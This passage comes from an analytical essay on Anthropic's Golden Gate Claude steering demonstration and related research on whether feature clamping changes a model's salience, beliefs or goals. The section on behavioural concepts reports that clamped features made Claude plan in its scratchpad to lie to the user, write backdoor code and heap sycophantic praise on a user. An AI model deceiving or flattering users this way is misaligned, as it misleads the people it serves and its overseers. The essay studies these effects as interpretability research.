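$$\sum_j w_j(\mathbf{v}_j + \mathbf{u}) = \sum_j w_j\mathbf{v}_j + \mathbf{u}$$

The head therefore passes on the extra bridge content $\mathbf{u}$ in full wherever it attends, even if that content doesn't attract any attention.

Two papers offer some evidence on whether steering works mainly by moving attention or by changing what attention heads copy. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, steered models by shifting only their queries. In texts of about 250 tokens, fewer than 30 tokens normally received 80% of the attention. Steering drew attention away from these tokens, especially at higher strengths. When the researchers removed the parts of the steering vector that moved attention most, the steering largely stopped working. But shifting the queries can only act by moving attention, whereas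 Anthropic's clamp also changes the values, which the heads copy. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026), a case study of steering models to refuse or accept requests, found that steering worked mainly through what the heads copy and hardly at all through where they attend. If the bridge clamp works similarly, its main effect is not to capture attention, though captured attention could still explain why the model sometimes misread questions.

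The third route is the text Claude has already written. Batson explained on Hard Fork that Claude is constantly reading what it has said so far and reacting to it. One sentence about the bridge makes another more likely, as it would in any language model. Researchers could measure this effect by switching the clamp off after the first such sentence and checking how soon Claude stops mentioning the bridge.

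### Do the later layers treat the bridge as present?

On the second route, successful steering doesn't establish that the later layers represent the bridge as actually present. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) show why in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*

They first built a case where an edit does change what the model computes from. They trained a model to keep a running record of a state through a series of moves, then altered the record's internal value at one token without changing the printed text. In two versions of the task, the model applied the next move to the altered value 80% and 91% of the time, compared with about 2% for similar edits in random directions. When the researchers changed the next move, the result changed to match, so the edit had given the model a new state to compute from rather than just a different answer.

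Shih and colleagues then tested ordinary steering vectors on two language tasks, translating English words into Spanish and putting verbs into the past tense. For each task, they compared the model's activations on prompts with correct examples to its activations on prompts with scrambled ones. Steering with a vector as long as this natural difference had very little effect. The vectors that worked were 26 and 77 times as long as the typical difference. They conclude that steering can work without reproducing the state the model would normally be in.

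The clamp also sets the bridge feature far higher than ordinary text does, so it could have made the model mention the bridge without making the later layers process a recipe as they would a passage about the bridge. The answer about spending $10 uses the fact that the bridge charges a toll, which might suggest that the later layers did process the prompt that way, but the model could also have recalled the toll as it would without the clamp, once it had written "Golden Gate Bridge".

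### Why fog and orange paint come along

All three routes predict that the bridge will come up whatever the task is, since the clamp is the same for a love story and a computer program. How often it comes up can still depend on the task. A modest push can decide a filename, since a filename can be almost anything, but to change the answer to a sum, the push has to overcome the high probability the model gives to the correct one.

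They also predict that related ideas will come up. Casey Newton, the other host of Hard Fork, remarked that the model brought up concepts related to the bridge, such as San Francisco and its fish soup. Willison's pelican was orange, and one step in the pretzel instructions the model gave him was to wipe away the fog.

Part of the reason may be geometric. Templeton and colleagues measured how close two features are by the cosine of the angle between their directions, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. The paper's text gives no figure for the bridge and Alcatraz, but suppose the cosine is 0.3. Clamping the bridge feature at ten times its maximum would then also add three times that maximum along the Alcatraz direction. The clamp doesn't change the Alcatraz feature's own setting, but a later layer that responds to that direction would pick up the extra amount.

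The other likely reason is that the model learned from text about the bridge, which often mentions fog and the bridge's colour, so layers that respond to the bridge would make those words more likely too. If this is right, related ideas should appear even in replies that never name the bridge. The user dlouapre saw a hint of this when trying to reproduce Anthropic's demonstration in Llama 3.1 8B with a feature for the Eiffel Tower. At a fairly low strength, the model's suggestions for starting a business did not mention the tower but seemed vaguely inspired by French food and culture.

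### What happens as the dose rises

The same reproduction has some of the best public data on how steering strength affects a model of this kind. dlouapre picked an Eiffel Tower feature in a middle layer, added its direction at a range of strengths, and ran 50 prompts at each strength. Another language model graded each reply from 0 to 2 on whether it included the tower, followed the instruction and read fluently.

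At low strengths, almost nothing changed. When the strength reached around half the length of a typical vector in that layer, references to the tower rose abruptly, while the grades for following the instruction and for fluency fell. At higher strengths, references to the tower fell again because the replies had turned into repetition such as "E E E E E". At the best setting, the average grades were about 0.75 for including the tower, 1.5 for following the instruction and 1.0 for fluency.

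So the response varies by degree only within a narrow range of amplification. The collapse at the highest strengths would be expected if a direct push on the output words overwhelmed everything else. The mixture of ordinary Claude and "bridgeness" that Batson described on Hard Fork fits the intermediate range, where the model still writes a recipe but the bridge influences some of what goes into it.

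Replacing addition with clamping made the Eiffel Tower appear more often without worsening the other grades. The best strength for the Eiffel Tower feature was about twice its observed maximum, and strengths above roughly four times the maximum almost always produced gibberish. It is unclear why Anthropic could clamp the bridge feature at ten times its maximum and still get coherent sentences. Claude 3 Sonnet may stay coherent under stronger clamping, but nobody outside Anthropic can check this.

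### Steering as a change of prior

In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) offer a formal account that fits this slow start and then sudden rise. They treat a language model as if it were estimating whether a target concept $c$ or its absence $c'$ applies. In their account, steering changes the prior for $c$, while text in the prompt supplies evidence for it.

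The account uses log-odds. If the probability of $c$ is $p$, the odds are $p/(1-p)$, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that. They are convenient because Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability on evidence, becomes addition: the final log-odds are the prior log-odds plus a term for the evidence. Bigelow and colleagues arrive at

$$\log \frac{p(c \mid x)}{p(c' \mid x)} = a\,m + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

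where $x$ is the prompt, $m$ is the strength of steering and $N$ is the number of examples of the target behaviour in the prompt. The starting log-odds are $b$, and $a$, $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ are constants that the researchers estimate from data.

The steering term comes from the linear representation hypothesis, under which a concept is a direction and adding $m$ units of it raises the log-odds that the concept applies by an amount proportional to $m$. This increase does not depend on the text, so it behaves like a change in the prior. In the evidence term, the exponent $1-\alpha$ is below one because each further example adds less than the one before.

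To test the formula, Bigelow and colleagues asked models whether they would make various statements, such as one about doing whatever it takes to get what they want. They used five sets of 1,000 questions, each matching a persona that the models normally avoid, such as a narcissist or someone who believes life has no meaning. The prompts included 0 to 128 earlier questions with the persona's answers. The researchers computed the steering vectors as differences between average activations.

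They fitted the four constants to results from 29 steering strengths and 25 prompt lengths, each an average over 100 random prompts. Then they checked the formula on strengths that they had left out of the fit. For Llama 3.1 8B, the predicted and actual probabilities had a correlation of 0.98, and the formula did about as well on a much larger Llama model. It also predicted how many examples would make the persona's answer more likely than not. Setting the log-odds to zero gives

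$$N^* = \left[-\frac{a\,m + b}{\gamma}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

and these predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with the observed crossover points.

The correlations are high, but the steering strengths left out of the fit mostly lay between strengths used in it, so the formula was largely interpolating. It also failed above a strength that varied by persona, where answers drifted towards an even split between yes and no, even after many examples. Bigelow and colleagues did not test features from a sparse autoencoder, which they leave to future work. Applying the formula to Golden Gate Claude means assuming that the clamp was below the point of breakdown and that a topic behaves like a persona.

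### A worked example

Let $c$ be the claim that the conversation concerns the Golden Gate Bridge, and let $N$ be the number of sentences about the bridge so far. The constants are invented. An ordinary conversation has a 1 in 1,000 chance of concerning the bridge, so the starting log-odds are $b = -6.9$. Each multiple of the feature's maximum adds 0.6 to the log-odds. The evidence term is $2\sqrt{N}$, so one sentence adds 2 and four sentences add 4.

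With the clamp at ten times the maximum and no sentences about the bridge yet, the log-odds are $6 - 6.9 = -0.9$, or a probability of 29%. After one sentence about the bridge, they are $-0.9 + 2 = 1.1$, or 75%.

| Clamp | No bridge sentences | One | Four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 0.1% | 0.7% | 5% |
| 5× | 2% | 13% | 52% |
| 10× | 29% | 75% | 96% |

In this example, the bridge becomes the likelier topic after about 12 sentences in the unclamped model, about four in the model clamped at 5×, and one at 10×. This shows how a clamp and the text it produces can reinforce each other, and why a small increase in clamp strength can matter much more at some points in a conversation than at others.

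Evidence can also make the bridge less likely. Suppose a detailed question about pasta subtracts 3 from the log-odds. With the clamp at 10×, the starting probability falls from 29% to 2%. That is still about 400 times what it would be without the clamp, but further evidence could lower it more. On this account, an unrelated question should weaken the intrusion but not eliminate it.

### Whether a raised prior is a belief

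Bigelow and colleagues call the quantity in their formula a belief. Their results are evidence that steering does more than make particular words more likely. The persona's answer was "Yes" to half of the questions and "No" to the other half, so making "Yes" more likely on every question couldn't have produced the pattern. Steering must have interacted with the content of the statements.

But the same curve would fit a model that became steadily more inclined to answer like a narcissist without representing anything as true. The formula describes how the log-odds of an answer change, and a change in either belief or inclination could produce that pattern.

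I don't think the fact that a prior kept high by a clamp never responds to evidence settles whether it can be a belief.

Under Bayes' rule, the prior stays in the sum no matter how much evidence arrives, but the total should change with the evidence. In the worked example, the question about pasta does lower the total.

Whether to call it belief depends more on what the probability is about. A language model's probability for the next word is both a forecast of the text and, under the simplest sampling, the rate at which the model will produce that word. For the claim that the bridge is about to come up, the same probability measures how strongly the model expects the bridge and how ready it is to mention it, so here "belief" and "salience" mean the same thing. Golden Gate Claude's expectation was also correct, because it did go on to mention the bridge.

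Salience and belief differ for other claims. A person with a song stuck in their head may expect to start humming it without believing that the radio is playing it. Similarly, the clamped model could be likely to mention the bridge without representing the user's question as being about the bridge, and it could do both without representing itself as a bridge. Researchers could show the clamped model a pasta recipe and ask whether the recipe is about a landmark, yes or no. "Yes" should become more common if the clamp raised the prior that the text concerns the bridge, but the answer should hardly change if the clamp only made bridge words more likely.

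### The ban on mentioning the bridge

The game in which Issa Rice banned any mention of the bridge is hard to interpret as evidence of salience, because the ban itself names the bridge. On the Bayesian account, each statement of the rule is further evidence that the conversation concerns the bridge, on top of any effect of the clamp.

Unclamped models have trouble with such bans too. In *Don't Think of the White Bear*, Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) gave nine open models prompts that named a topic and told them not to mention a particular word. They then added filler text of various kinds and lengths and measured the probability of the forbidden word. In most of the models, the ban made the word more likely, especially when the filler was about a related subject. The largest model showed little or no such effect. The comparison prompts omitted the ban, so some of the increase may come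 from naming the word rather than banning it.

The leaks in Rice's game fit the salience reading better than the outright failures do. In riceissa's transcript, fog, marine winds and a bright orange colour appeared in replies that were meant to avoid the subject. Ramnauth and Scassellati found a similar effect in models without a clamp. Even when the models avoided a forbidden word, the concept still influenced what they wrote. In their example, a model told to describe a kitchen without mentioning knives might still mention chopping boards.

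Newton said that the model had "intrusive thoughts" about the bridge, and Roose compared the clamp to giving it a neurosis, while admitting that he was anthropomorphising. In people, trying not to think of a white bear can backfire. The usual explanation, as Mann and colleagues summarise it, is that people have to keep the bear in mind to check that they are complying. A model told not to mention the bridge may face something similar. But the clamp would keep the bridge active even without that instruction, so the intrusions don't start with an attempt to suppress them.

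*Emergence of psychopathological computations in large language models* (2025) describes features in language models for thoughts that resemble psychiatric symptoms. These features activate more strongly when the text expresses the thought more intensely, so it is reasonable to speak of a thought being more or less active in a model. This finding doesn't show that an active thought is unwelcome to the model, which is a large part of what makes a thought intrusive for a person.

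### Praise and the first person

Salience alone doesn't predict that the model will praise the bridge, since a topic can come up constantly in a neutral or hostile tone. The simplest explanation for the praise is that the model associates the bridge with an admiring tone. People often write about the bridge as visitors or to attract visitors, so a model that produces typical text about it will call it iconic and breathtaking. Researchers could test this by amplifying concepts that people usually write about with dislike. If the model also wrote about those with dislike, its praise of the bridge would need no further explanation. Clamping the hatred feature made the model alternate between abuse and condemning itself, which suggests that amplifying a concept doesn't always make a model write about it fondly.

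This explanation fits "iconic" well, but it fits the model's statement that it was "particularly fascinated" by the bridge less well. That phrase could also come from travel writing, which contains plenty of first-person enthusiasm. But the model used it when answering "who are you?", in a reply that also gave its name and maker, so it reads as a description of Claude.

The model's claim to be the bridge is even harder to explain by salience alone. Salience makes the bridge likely to appear somewhere in an answer about physical form, but "I have no physical form, though I often think about the Golden Gate Bridge" would fit that explanation equally well. Explaining "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" requires a further assumption, such as that the question leaves a slot for an object and the bridge fills it.

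In dlouapre's Eiffel Tower reproduction, steering changed the model's answer to "Who are you?" at a lower strength than it changed its business ideas. This is puzzling because training gives chatbots a standard answer to that question, which one might expect to resist steering more than an open request for business ideas does. At a strength of 8, the model answered the identity question by pretending to be a large metal structure, while the business ideas showed no clear effect. At 11, the business ideas clearly mentioned the tower, and the identity answer had broken down into repetition.

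These are single examples from a small model, but they suggest that the added vector can change the answer to a short question about identity at a lower strength than it needs for other topics. This may be because a three-word prompt contains little else to compete with the vector. A researcher could test this explanation by asking the same question at the end of a long conversation about something else and increasing the vector's strength until the answer changes.

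## Desire: whether the clamp gave the model a goal

Salience explains why the bridge kept turning up, but some of Golden Gate Claude's replies look more purposeful. The model recommended paying the bridge toll and eating on the bridge, praised the view, and told Issa Rice that it "clearly cannot resist" bringing the bridge up. It returned to the bridge whatever the request, like a person who badly wants to talk about something.

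In the research paper, Templeton and colleagues also use the language of desire, writing that steering can modify the model's "demeanor, preferences, stated goals, and biases". But that list is about steering in general, and they describe the effect of the bridge clamp only as "thematically-related" behaviour. A stated goal is also just one the model says it has, and it may not guide anything the model does.

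### What a desire adds to frequent mention

Someone who wants coffee and someone with a coffee jingle stuck in their head both have coffee on their mind, but only the first is trying to get it. If they find the tin at home empty, they walk to the shop in the rain, and they stop looking once they have a cup. They use different means to the same end, get around an obstacle, put up with discomfort, and pursue something they can get. The person with the jingle does none of this and hums it wherever they go, even after they have a cup of coffee.

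Of the signs of desire, the one Golden Gate Claude shows best is using varied means to reach the same end. It brought up the bridge through the toll, the car in the love story and the file called goldengatebridge.txt. But the variety could come from the users, since the clamp applied the same push when one asked about money and another asked for code. Better evidence would be a step that has nothing to do with the bridge but leads to it later. For example, a model that wanted to discuss the bridge might finish a pasta recipe quickly and ask where the user was going on holiday. The clamp favours words related to the bridge, so it explains those words without any desire, but it wouldn't so easily explain a step like that. None of the published replies seems to contain one. In the chat that riceissa saved, the model even offered to stop mentioning the bridge and suggested basing the game on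 other landmarks.

There is only weak evidence that the model would sacrifice anything to mention the bridge. The pretzel recipe it gave Simon Willison was useless, but this may simply be because strong steering can damage a model's general ability. Nothing suggests that the model weighed a good recipe against a mention of the bridge. Penalising mentions of the bridge would measure only how strong the tendency to mention it is, as the example with $p$ and $u$ showed. A more informative test would require something that a bare push towards the bridge wouldn't help the model do, such as an hour of tedious work on something else before it could mention the bridge.

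Rice's ban on the subject is the only real obstacle in the published replies. The model kept mentioning the bridge, but the clamp acts at every token, so this persistence takes no effort or ingenuity. A system with a goal might have declined to play, bargained for an exception, or behaved perfectly for ten replies to get the rule lifted. The model agreed to every round. The best evidence for a desire is that it twice treated losing as a reason to give up. It said after the first round that it would stop trying to avoid the subject, and at the end that it should "embrace it". This resembles a person abandoning a diet after one lapse. But the model immediately accepted when Rice proposed a second round.

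It is also unclear what would satisfy the supposed desire. A desire that $p$ is satisfied when $p$ is true, and here $p$ might be that the bridge comes up in conversation, that the user visits it, or that the model sees it. The replies fit all of these about equally well. A desire can continue while it is being satisfied, as when someone who wants to play chess all afternoon is doing so. But satisfying a desire should make some difference, and the model's replies were just as cheerful when they didn't mention the bridge as when they did.

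### Agreeing to stop, then failing

The model's behavior in the avoidance game looks more like a loss of control than the pursuit of a goal. It promised not to mention the bridge and named it in the same sentence. Its lapses served no visible purpose, since promising to avoid the bridge is a poor way to start a long conversation about it. Templeton and colleagues describe another clamp similarly, comparing the amplification of hatred features to forcing the model to do something "it's been trained to strongly resist".

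But people also promise to give up things they want, and fail. A smoker who swears off cigarettes on Monday and lights one on Tuesday hasn't shown that they never wanted to smoke. If anything, breaking a promise like this is often a sign of strong desire.

I think this is a good reply, but the broken promise isn't what tells us that the smoker wants cigarettes.

We can infer the desire from the walk to the shop at eleven at night and the money spent there, because people also break promises without any such desire. A speaker who promises not to say "um" will probably say it, apologise and say it again without wanting to. Golden Gate Claude's lapses could be of either kind, and the published replies contain no evidence of desire comparable to the walk to the shop.

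The model's remark that it couldn't resist doesn't settle whether the clamp gave it a goal. In English, "I couldn't resist" is often a light apology for a joke. In the same chat, the model also wrote that it had no fixation on the bridge, and Yamin and colleagues found that models describe their own preferences poorly.

### Talking about the bridge and changing the world

Wanting to talk about the bridge is different from wanting something to happen to it. A person might want more people to visit the bridge, or want the city to keep it well painted, and still rarely mention it. Someone else might love talking about the bridge but not care if it fell down, as long as people still wanted to hear about it.

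A chat demonstration can hardly distinguish a goal of promoting the bridge from a tendency to mention it. The model could act only by writing text, and the obvious way to get a user to visit the bridge is to write about it. Anthropic reports that the model recommended paying the toll, which could be promotion of the bridge or just another mention of it.

A user could have offered to give $100 towards the bridge's upkeep if the model's next answer didn't mention the bridge. This would have given the model a reason to keep quiet if it wanted the bridge to do well, but not if it only wanted to talk about it. As a control, the user could have made the same offer on behalf of a lighthouse. The test would be informative only if the model didn't mention the bridge, because a model that did mention it might have wanted the money for the bridge but been unable to stop itself.

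### Concepts that are ways of acting

Some of the features that Templeton and colleagues amplified represent ways of behaving rather than objects like the bridge. One responds to secrecy and discretion, in passages about black-ops teams, anonymous donations and secret court orders. The researchers clamped it at five times its maximum and gave the model a scratchpad, a space for writing out its reasoning before it answers. In the scratchpad, the model wrote a plan to lie to the user and keep a secret.

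This plan to be secretive looks much more like a goal than a recipe with fog in it does. The model wrote down an outcome and a way to bring it about, and a written plan can guide the answer that follows. But the clamp may work the same way in both cases. Amplifying a concept makes the model produce text on that theme, so just as amplifying a landmark produces mentions of the landmark, amplifying secrecy in an assistant's private reasoning would naturally produce an assistant that plans to be secretive.

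People usually keep secrets for a reason, such as protecting someone or gaining an advantage. Zvi Mowshowitz observes in *i am the golden gate bridge* that the amplified features led Claude to lie "without any other reason to be doing so". The model could still have wanted secrecy for its own sake, but one example can't show whether it would have found another way to hide the information if the first had failed.

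Another clamp suggests that a model can act out a concept without pursuing the goal that goes with it. When a feature for backdoors was amplified, Claude wrote code that opens a hidden way into a computer and named a variable "socket_backdoor". A programmer who wanted the backdoor to survive a review would not label it, so the code fits the theme of backdoors very well but would work badly as an attempt to plant one.

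The sycophancy clamp is a less clear case. A user claimed to have invented the saying "Stop and smell the roses". Unaltered Claude politely explained that the saying was old, while the model with its sycophantic praise feature clamped to five times its maximum called the user "an unmatched genius". That reply would make sense if the model had a goal of pleasing the user, but it is also what we would expect from heavily amplified praise alone.

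Later researchers have steered character traits more directly with persona vectors. Like older steering vectors, these are differences between average activations, but as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, researchers can build one from a plain-language description of the trait alone. A trait such as sycophancy affects what a model does across many subjects, so steering it could plausibly produce more goal-like behaviour than amplifying the concept of a landmark. Researchers would still need to look at what the model chooses when it has alternatives to show that it has a desire.

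### Steering what a model chooses

*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment to find an evaluative representation, one that tracks how favourable something is to the model and not just what it is like. In the paper's example, representing ice cream as good is evaluative, while representing it as cold is descriptive. By this standard, the Golden Gate Bridge feature looks descriptive.

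They gave two open models pairs of tasks and let the models choose which to carry out. From many such choices they estimated a utility for each task, a number that is higher for tasks the model tends to pick. They then trained a simple formula to predict the utility $\mu$ from the model's internal vector $\mathbf{x}$ at the end of the prompt:

$$\hat{\mu} = \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{x} + b$$

They call the direction $\mathbf{w}$ the preference vector. On tasks left out of training, its predictions correlated with the measured utilities at about 0.87 for Gemma-3-27B and 0.94 for Qwen-3.5-122B.

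The researchers then steered Gemma's choices on 150 pairs of tasks. They added the preference vector at the words describing one task and subtracted it at the words describing the other. At the strongest setting, the model chose the favoured task about 99% of the time, compared with about 1% when the signs were reversed. A random vector of the same length had no effect. The steering worked about as well when one task was harmful and the other benign.

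The push was only 6% as long as a typical vector in that layer. In the Eiffel Tower reproduction, references to the tower rose sharply only when the push reached about half the typical length. The comparison is loose because the models and behaviours differ, but it suggests that a well-chosen direction can change a model's choices without overwhelming the rest of its processing.

The vector seems to follow what the current character prefers, and not just what the text is about. This counts against the objection that it only makes a task more noticeable, which would be salience again. When Gilg and colleagues told the model that it adored cheese, the vector's scores for tasks about cheese changed in line with the model's choices, with a correlation of about 0.95. When they had Gemma play an evil character, the scores switched from favouring benign tasks to favouring harmful ones, while those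 from a formula trained on a separate model's representation of the same text did not.

The same steering didn't work on Qwen, and Gilg and colleagues don't claim that theirs is the only direction that tracks preferences. In their experiment, the model only had to choose between two tasks, with no penalty to accept or obstacle to overcome. Gilg and colleagues also mention related work by Anthropic researchers, who found directions for 171 emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and showed that these affect what the model writes.

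The bridge clamp differs from this experiment in where the vector goes. Gilg and colleagues pushed two options in opposite directions, while the clamp adds nearly the same vector everywhere. Suppose that a researcher clamps a landmark feature in an open model and reads the preference score at the same layer. If the clamp adds $k$ units of the landmark's direction $\mathbf{d}$, the score becomes

$$\mathbf{w} \cdot (\mathbf{x} + k\mathbf{d}) + b = \hat{\mu} + k\,\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{d}$$

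The extra term is the same for every task, so the clamp doesn't directly make a task about the bridge score higher than a task about tax. The ranking could still change in later layers, which process the clamped vector together with the description of each task. A researcher could check this by reading the score in a later layer, using a formula trained on that layer, but nobody has published this measurement. If tasks about the bridge rose relative to others, as tasks about cheese did, that would be some evidence that the clamp had created a preference.

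### "Wanting" without a considered goal

Incentive salience, a concept from the psychologist Kent Berridge and his colleagues, falls between salience and a considered desire. They also call it "wanting", in quotation marks. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* distinguishes it from ordinary wanting, which is directed at a goal and rests on memories and expectations about what an action will bring. "Wanting" is a pull towards a particular thing, often set off by a cue that makes the thing attractive and hard to ignore. The two usually occur together, but one can occur without the other, as when an addict craves a drug that they no longer enjoy and have decided to give up.

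Nguyen and Berridge (2025), in *Wanting what hurts*, produced an extreme case in rats. Whenever a rat came within two centimetres of a metal rod that gave electric shocks, a laser activated neurons in its central amygdala, a region involved in motivation. Control rats touched the rod a few times, then avoided it, receiving about two shocks a day on average. Stimulated rats kept going back and received about 14. When the researchers put a barrier in front of the rod, the stimulated rats climbed over it and got shocked 10 to 12 times in a 20-minute session, compared with about once for the controls.

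The attraction depended heavily on the laser. On a day without it, contacts with the rod fell to about 22% of their earlier level in one group and under 15% in another, then rose again when the laser came back. About 40% of the stimulated rats wouldn't work for the laser alone but were still strongly drawn to the rod. This suggests that the stimulation made the rod itself attractive, rather than simply rewarding the rats for touching it.

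Golden Gate Claude clearly resembles this case, because in both, researchers stimulated something inside a system and it kept returning to one object against its apparent interests. Incentive salience would also explain how the model could agree to avoid the bridge and then fail, since "wanting" something can persist even when a person has decided against it.

The comparison is weaker in other respects. The laser came on only near the rod, so its effect was tied to that object, while the clamp stayed on regardless of what the model was doing. The rats also accepted pain and climbed a barrier, and Golden Gate Claude did nothing comparable. According to *The central amygdala recruits mesocorticolimbic circuitry for pursuit of reward or pain*, an earlier study of the same effect, the rats show that "wanting" can occur without any liking. Golden Gate Claude, by contrast, expressed a great deal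 of liking and never had to work for anything.

Incentive salience is therefore a possible middle reading, but the chats don't provide the evidence it needs. The pull counts as "wanting" only if it gets the model to do something else in order to reach the bridge, as it got the rats to cross the barrier. Putting a topic into the model's text isn't enough.

### A costly-choice test

In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) let unaltered Claude models act as agents in a virtual building with four rooms of letters. One room had letters on subjects the model had said it liked, and the others had coding problems, repetitive tasks and criticism of the model. In some sessions, entering the favourite room cost 20 coins and the room of criticism cost 2.

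Claude Opus 4 still read the most letters in its favourite room, an average of 6.0 per session compared with 4.0 in the cheapest room. When the researchers instead paid the agents to enter rooms, and paid the most for the room of criticism, Claude Sonnet 4 mostly switched to that room. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had shown almost no preference even when every room was free.

Nobody had told the agents what the coins were for, so it is unclear whether spending them was a real cost. Opus 4 sometimes acted as if it had run out of coins when it had plenty left, and both Sonnet models got stuck in loops. Tagliabue and Dung began by looking for topics that a model keeps returning to, even when told not to. Golden Gate Claude would easily have passed that first step, so the choices that follow matter more.

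To test a clamped model, an experimenter could give the agent an ordinary job, such as sorting files, and a limited number of actions. The agent could also press switch 3, but only after using 20 of those actions to check unrelated invoices. The experimenter would tell the agent in half of the runs that switch 3 pays for work on the Golden Gate Bridge, and in the other half that it cancels the payment. Both versions connect switch 3 with the bridge, so greater salience might make the agent press it more often in both. A desire to see the bridge looked after should make the agent press it more often when it pays for the work and less often when it cancels the payment.

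The control would be the same model with a different landmark clamped, such as the Eiffel Tower, at a strength that makes the tower come up in ordinary chats as often as the bridge does. Here are some invented results:

| Clamped concept | Presses switch when it pays | Presses switch when it cancels | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eiffel Tower | 30% | 10% | 1.35 |
| Bridge, if it is only more salient | 60% | 28% | 1.35 |
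| Bridge, if the model wants the work done | 70% | 5% | 3.79 |

The Eiffel Tower row has a gap because even a model with no interest in the bridge may prefer funding repairs to cancelling them. If salience adds the same amount to the log-odds in both versions, it raises both percentages and leaves the gap in log-odds unchanged. A desire for the outcome widens that gap.

The researchers could then vary the number of invoices to see how much effort the agent will make for the outcome. They could break the switch and see whether the agent tries another way to make the payment, such as writing to the finance office. They could also tell it that the work now has all the money it needs. An agent that wanted the work funded should then stop paying, while one merely pushed towards the bridge might keep paying. To test for a desire to talk about the bridge, they could replace the payment with a later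 assignment to write about it.

A heavily clamped agent might get all of this wrong because it is confused. The researchers should therefore use a fairly weak clamp and ask the agent, in separate runs, what switch 3 does. If it can't say whether the switch pays or cancels, its choices aren't evidence of what it wants.

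## Self-correction and awareness of the amplified concept

The clamp did not change Claude 3 Sonnet's weights, so the model still had all it had learned about answering the question a user asked. Its reactions to its own bridge-filled answers are therefore further evidence about its state. A model that believed it was a bridge would have no reason to retract the claim. A model with an intrusive topic might notice that an answer had gone wrong and try again, while one with a new goal might defend the answer, for example by arguing that the bridge belonged in the recipe.

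Golden Gate Claude objected to its own output at least once. Transformer's *Claude can identify its 'intrusive thoughts'*, a news article about later Anthropic research, describes a user who asked for an apple pie recipe that left out the bridge. The model wrote a few steps, then said that after 30 minutes of baking "the iconic orange bridge will come into view". It began the next paragraph with "Whoops, let me start over", but then said that it had no valid way to picture making an apple pie while leaving out the bridge. The "Whoops" is consistent with the bridge being an intrusive topic. The explanation that followed is harder to interpret, since it could be an admission of failure or an excuse for keeping the bridge in.

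### The hatred clamp

Templeton and colleagues saw a more violent reaction when they clamped a feature related to hatred and slurs at 20 times its maximum. Claude alternated between racist abuse and attacks on itself for having written it. It called its output "racist hate speech from a deplorable bot" and said it should be eliminated from the internet. They found this unnerving, partly because the self-criticism suggested "an internal conflict of sorts".

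The clamp pushes equally hard at every token, so it can't explain the alternation by itself. But the text changes as the model writes. Once the model has written a racist sentence, the later layers process that sentence like any other, and Anthropic had trained Claude to condemn racist statements. Once it has written a condemnation, there is less to condemn, and the clamp's push towards abuse again has the stronger effect. On this account, the conflict is between a constant push and a trained response to the text so far.

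The clamp may also have contributed to the self-criticism, since calling oneself deplorable and wanting to be eliminated is hateful language. Ordinary Claude would probably have apologised more mildly. Templeton and colleagues had a feature for internal conflicts and dilemmas that might have helped here. It was active in their experiment on forgetting a word, where clamping it at twice its maximum made the model admit that it couldn't forget. They don't report whether this feature was active while the model condemned itself.

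The hatred case is also weak evidence about the bridge case, because Claude's training gave it strong reasons to object to slurs, while its only reason to object to talk of bridges is that it is usually irrelevant.

### Restarts under steering

McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, tested whether models object to content only because it is irrelevant. They asked five open models 38 practical questions, such as how to fold a fitted sheet or solve a quadratic equation. They added the direction of an unrelated SAE feature to the residual stream at every token of the answer. They excluded features that the question would normally activate. They also excluded features with abstract labels, because it is hard to recognise when an answer drifts towards an abstract theme.

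The researchers set the strength separately for each feature, so that a model's first attempt at an answer scored about 30 out of 100 on average. Much weaker steering hardly changed the answers, and much stronger steering produced gibberish. Unlike the Golden Gate clamp, this steering was not applied to the user's question.

Claude 4.5 Haiku, acting as judge, divided each answer into attempts and scored each attempt. It counted a new attempt only where the text explicitly started over, with words like "Wait, that's not right" or "Let me try again". McKenzie and colleagues call it endogenous steering resistance when an answer restarts this way and its last attempt scores higher than its first.

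In one example, researchers asked Llama 3.3 70B how to calculate a probability while steering it with a feature for body positions. The model began explaining probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying down. Then it wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly sensible explanation, which raised its score from 0 to 75. The second attempt still contained a stray reference to Snell's law, which describes how light bends.

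Llama 3.3 70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 steered answers. About half of the restarts helped, which gives the study's main figure of 3.8%, or roughly 185 answers. The other four models all stayed below 1%. They were three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 and a smaller Llama, the one dlouapre steered with an Eiffel Tower feature. Llama 3.3 70B may do better because it is larger, but it also differs from the others in architecture or training, and five models are too few to separate these explanations.

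| Llama 3.3 70B | Answers with a restart | Answers that restarted and improved |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0% | 0% |
| Steering | 7.4% | 3.8% |
| Steering, 26 selected features switched off | 5.5% | 2.8% |
| Steering, 26 random features switched off | 7.9% | 4.2% |
| Steering, with an instruction to get back on track | 31.7% | 14.8% |

The first row is a control, because chatbots might sometimes say "wait" without steering. Across all five models, the judge found no restarts in 7,892 unsteered answers. The effect also does not depend on SAE features. When McKenzie and colleagues steered Llama 3.3 70B with directions derived from random Wikipedia articles, 3.6% of 278 answers restarted and improved.

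### What sets off a restart

A restart could mean that the model detects the disturbance inside itself, or that it detects that the text it has just written is off topic.

To separate these, the researchers took the first 500 to 2,000 characters of steered answers that had wandered off, and had the same model continue them with no steering at all. It restarted in 7.0 to 13.5% of cases, depending on the length of the opening, and about 95% of those restarts improved the answer. With steering on throughout, the model restarted on the same questions only 2 to 3% of the time, and about half of its restarts helped. (This is below the overall 7.4% because the researchers needed questions on which the model had stayed off topic for a while.)

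So the off-topic text is enough to make the model restart, without any internal signal that something is wrong. Steering also appears to make the model worse at both noticing and fixing off-topic text.

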